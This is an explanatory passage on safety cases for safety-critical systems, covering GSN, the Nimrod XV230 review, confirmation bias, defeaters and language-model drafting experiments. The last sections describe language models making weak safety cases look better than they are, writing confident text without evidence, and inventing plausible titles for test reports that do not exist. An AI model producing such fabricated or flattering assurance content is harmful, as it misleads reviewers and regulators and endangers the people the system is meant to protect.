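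These scores are harder to check than the barrier probabilities in the runway example. An engineer can count how often a barrier fails and correct a wrong estimate, but finding out how often "99% confident in this argument" turns out to be right would require following many similar arguments for years. The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed also had concerns about quantitative methods. A low score may still be useful if it prompts someone to ask which claim caused it, but it would be unwise to approve a system because its score exceeded a threshold.

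### Are the systems any safer?

Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, and they describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. All three work at York, where GSN was developed, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh.

Prescriptive standards, which critics of safety cases often prefer, are not much better supported by evidence. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. Aviation software has a good safety record, but this could be due to the standards, the engineers, the pilots who catch mistakes, or all three.

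A direct test would be very difficult. Serious accidents are rare, companies keep most safety cases private, and no company will build the same aircraft twice to compare two ways of assuring its safety. Comparing a safety case with nothing would also be the wrong comparison, because the money spent on the safety case could have paid for more testing.

Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a GSN safety case with a detailed table of hazards and with the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys and observation to find out whether engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards had improved. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

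They offer two hypotheses for the study. A clearer and more rigorous argument might make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system, which engineers already understand well, but might reduce safety events for an aircraft that taxis itself. If so, structured arguments would be most useful for the kind of system that contains learned models. They add that too much formality could be counterproductive, because mathematical notation makes it harder for people to communicate and can hide doubts that are difficult to formalise. They have not tested these plausible guesses. They doubt that industry would pay for the full study, and think close observation of real projects is more practical.

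### The loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft with the serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In his 2009 review, he concluded that fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from the aircraft's design and later modifications, and had existed for decades.

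The Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought this work had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws. Instead, he found a document full of errors that missed the most important dangers. His main criticisms were:

- The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.
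- BAE Systems presented its work as finished although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.
- QinetiQ endorsed the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong.

One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, particularly as people studied this safety case so closely only because the aircraft crashed. But it does show that a safety case and an independent adviser do not guarantee that anyone has thought hard about the danger. A good safety case could have saved 14 lives, because analysts who searched carefully could have found the fuel and the hot duct.

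### Confirmation bias

Leveson argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that even careful engineers can misjudge safety when they write a safety case. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away evidence against it, and an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe starts with the conclusion. Leveson would rather ask engineers to show how the system could be unsafe, as her own method, STPA, requires.

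Whether engineers have to support or refute a claim could affect how they test the shuttle, even if they report their results honestly. An engineer who has to support G16 (the claim that the detector rarely misses a pedestrian) might film 3,000 students walking upright in good light and sincerely consider this a large test, while one who has to refute it would look for harder cases, such as people stepping out from behind vans.

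Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that companies write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" looks like an example. But a safety case may not make the bias worse than other methods would, since a team that believed its aircraft was safe could fill in a hazard table or a compliance checklist just as carelessly. An experiment could help settle whether it does by giving two groups of engineers the same evidence, asking one to argue that the system is safe and the other to say how it could kill someone, and comparing the dangers they find.

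### Recording doubts in the argument

Supporters of structured arguments have responded by adding ways to record doubts. Since 2021, the GSN standard has let anyone attach a challenge to any element or arrow in a diagram. A dashed arrow runs from the challenge to its target, and a cross marks anything the challenge has defeated. In the standard's terms, a challenge is a rebuttal if it is a claim with its own supporting argument, and undercutting if it refers directly to counter-evidence.

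The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns authors to choose carefully which part of an argument to challenge. Suppose a reviewer learns that the lidar trials took place only in dry weather. The reviewer should challenge the arrow from the trial report to G3, the claim that the lidar brake works, rather than the report itself, which may be completely accurate. Dry trials do not support a claim that includes wet days. In response, the company could run trials in the rain, or narrow the claim and park the shuttle when it rains.

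The Goal Structuring Notation standard leaves experts to judge how the failure of one goal affects the goals above it. If one of three sub-goals fails, the goal above may fall, or may survive with weaker support. The standard also lets authors keep a challenge in the final diagram as a doubt they have accepted, so a regulator can see it and disagree. However, a diagram with no challenges looks the same whether a hostile team spent a month looking for flaws or nobody looked.

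*Eliminative argumentation*, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, bases the whole argument on doubts. The author lists reasons why each claim might be false and tries to eliminate them, gaining confidence with each one eliminated. This is a good discipline, but counting eliminated doubts can mislead. Eliminating 19 out of 20 is a bad result if the remaining doubt is that the brakes fail on ice. The author also decides which doubts go on the list.

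Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the author to keep trying to refute the argument until no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. NCC Group's *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* (2024) presents the method and software that supports it. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a research tool that builds an argument from a top claim, the available evidence and a set of "theories", which are general rules for when a claim follows from smaller ones. The tool can also identify evidence that the argument never uses. Reviewers can then spend most of their time checking whether each theory is valid and applies to the system.

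There is little evidence for any of these methods. Diemert and colleagues show that practitioners use defeaters, which suggests that they find them worthwhile. But the important question is whether reviewers who use defeaters reject more unsafe systems without also rejecting more safe ones, and researchers can't answer it with interviews or worked examples. Bloomfield himself calls for proper evaluation and a shared collection of cases for testing such tools.

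Independent review is an older way to counter bias, and aviation depends heavily on it. According to Rushby, DO-178C requires independence for 33 of the 71 objectives at level A, but for only 5 of the 26 at level D. Independent review makes sense because reviewers who did not write the argument have less to lose by finding a fault. But the Nimrod's adviser was nominally independent, and Greenwell's reviewers, who had no stake in the systems, mostly found different faults. The shuttle company should therefore hire at least two reviewers, have them work separately, and ask what each has read.

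### Arguments written by language models

Safety cases are slow to write. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) cites an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to 400 documents. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to let a language model write the first draft.

Bloomfield points out that the difficulty is not always a bad thing, and distinguishes three kinds of struggle:

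| What happens | Example with the shuttle | What a language model might do |
|---|---|---|
| People struggle, and *therefore* write a good case | An engineer cannot finish the argument for G12 and discovers that two barriers share a power supply | Finish the argument, so that nobody discovers the problem |
| People struggle, but write a good case *anyway* | An engineer spends a week matching test reports to goals | Save most of the week |
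| People struggle and write a *bad* case | A tired team copies an argument from another vehicle | Improve the case, or make it look better than it is |

Bloomfield notes that British nuclear regulation treats the safety case as a way for an operator to show that it understands its plant. An operator that has not read its own argument cannot show this, however good the argument is. A company that instead thinks of the safety case as a document will want to remove all the difficulty of working through it.

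The published experiments cover only parts of the task. Odu and colleagues turned GSN patterns into formal rules and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in the patterns for particular systems. The models could produce arguments that followed the patterns, but they had trouble with some relationships between elements and fell short of human experts. Odu and colleagues recommend that people and models share the work.

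In March 2025, Bloomfield reported two preliminary experiments of his own. The first used Google's Gemini Pro to translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form that other software could reason about. The model then translated each claim back into English for comparison with the original. The new version matched the original wording directly for 101 claims, preserved the meaning for 148, and changed or lost the meaning for 36, or about 13%. If errors are independent, an argument that rests on ten claims has only about a one in four chance of keeping the meaning of all ten.

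Some of the losses matter greatly in a safety argument, as when the model dropped the words "necessary to support safe operations" from one claim. Bloomfield also warns that translating back into English can hide a mistake. If the original mentions a threat assessment without a verb, the model has to supply one. It might write that the assessment *is adequate* when the engineers meant only that someone had *performed* it, and the translation back would then repeat the error.

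In the second experiment, Bloomfield gave ChatGPT and Gemini Pro a project report on HARDENS, a nuclear protection system, and asked them to extract its claims and list possible defeaters. Both raised sensible concerns, such as errors in the verification tools and wrong assumptions about the hardware. Each also raised points the other missed, so together they gave him a useful second opinion. Neither model found the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they did find its general class.

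He also estimated the total number of defeaters from the overlap between the lists, using the same calculation as for the shuttle's two hazard teams. The full lists gave about 70, and the 20 most important entries gave about 30. He calls the results "not meaningful" and warns that similar training data makes the two models' lists less independent.

Language models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the error rates may now be much lower, but someone would have to repeat the tests on current models to find out. A better test would also check whether engineers who work with a model find more real faults than engineers who work alone. Bloomfield found that discussing defeaters with the models helped him think, but he also found it somewhat addictive, and he warns that long lists of minor doubts can distract people from the important ones.

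Fluent text is particularly dangerous in a safety case because reviewers normally use the quality of the writing to find weak parts of the argument. When an engineer doesn't understand why the lidar brake should work in low sun, the paragraph about it is often vague or missing, so a reviewer knows to question it. A language model can write a confident paragraph whether or not a low-sun trial took place. It can also fill the GSN circle below G14 with a plausible title, such as "Report on low-sun braking trials", for a report that doesn't exist or covers only cloudy days. The diagram then has no undeveloped goals, and a reviewer can find the flaw only by trying to read the report.

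The shuttle company could reduce this danger by checking the evidence before anyone reads the argument. Someone other than the author would open every cited report, confirm that it covers the current version of the detector, and record the weather, light and number of trials. A second model could help search the files, but a person should make the final check, because two models may miss the same false citation for the same reason. For G14, that person should be able to give the date when the engineers tested the brake in low sun.
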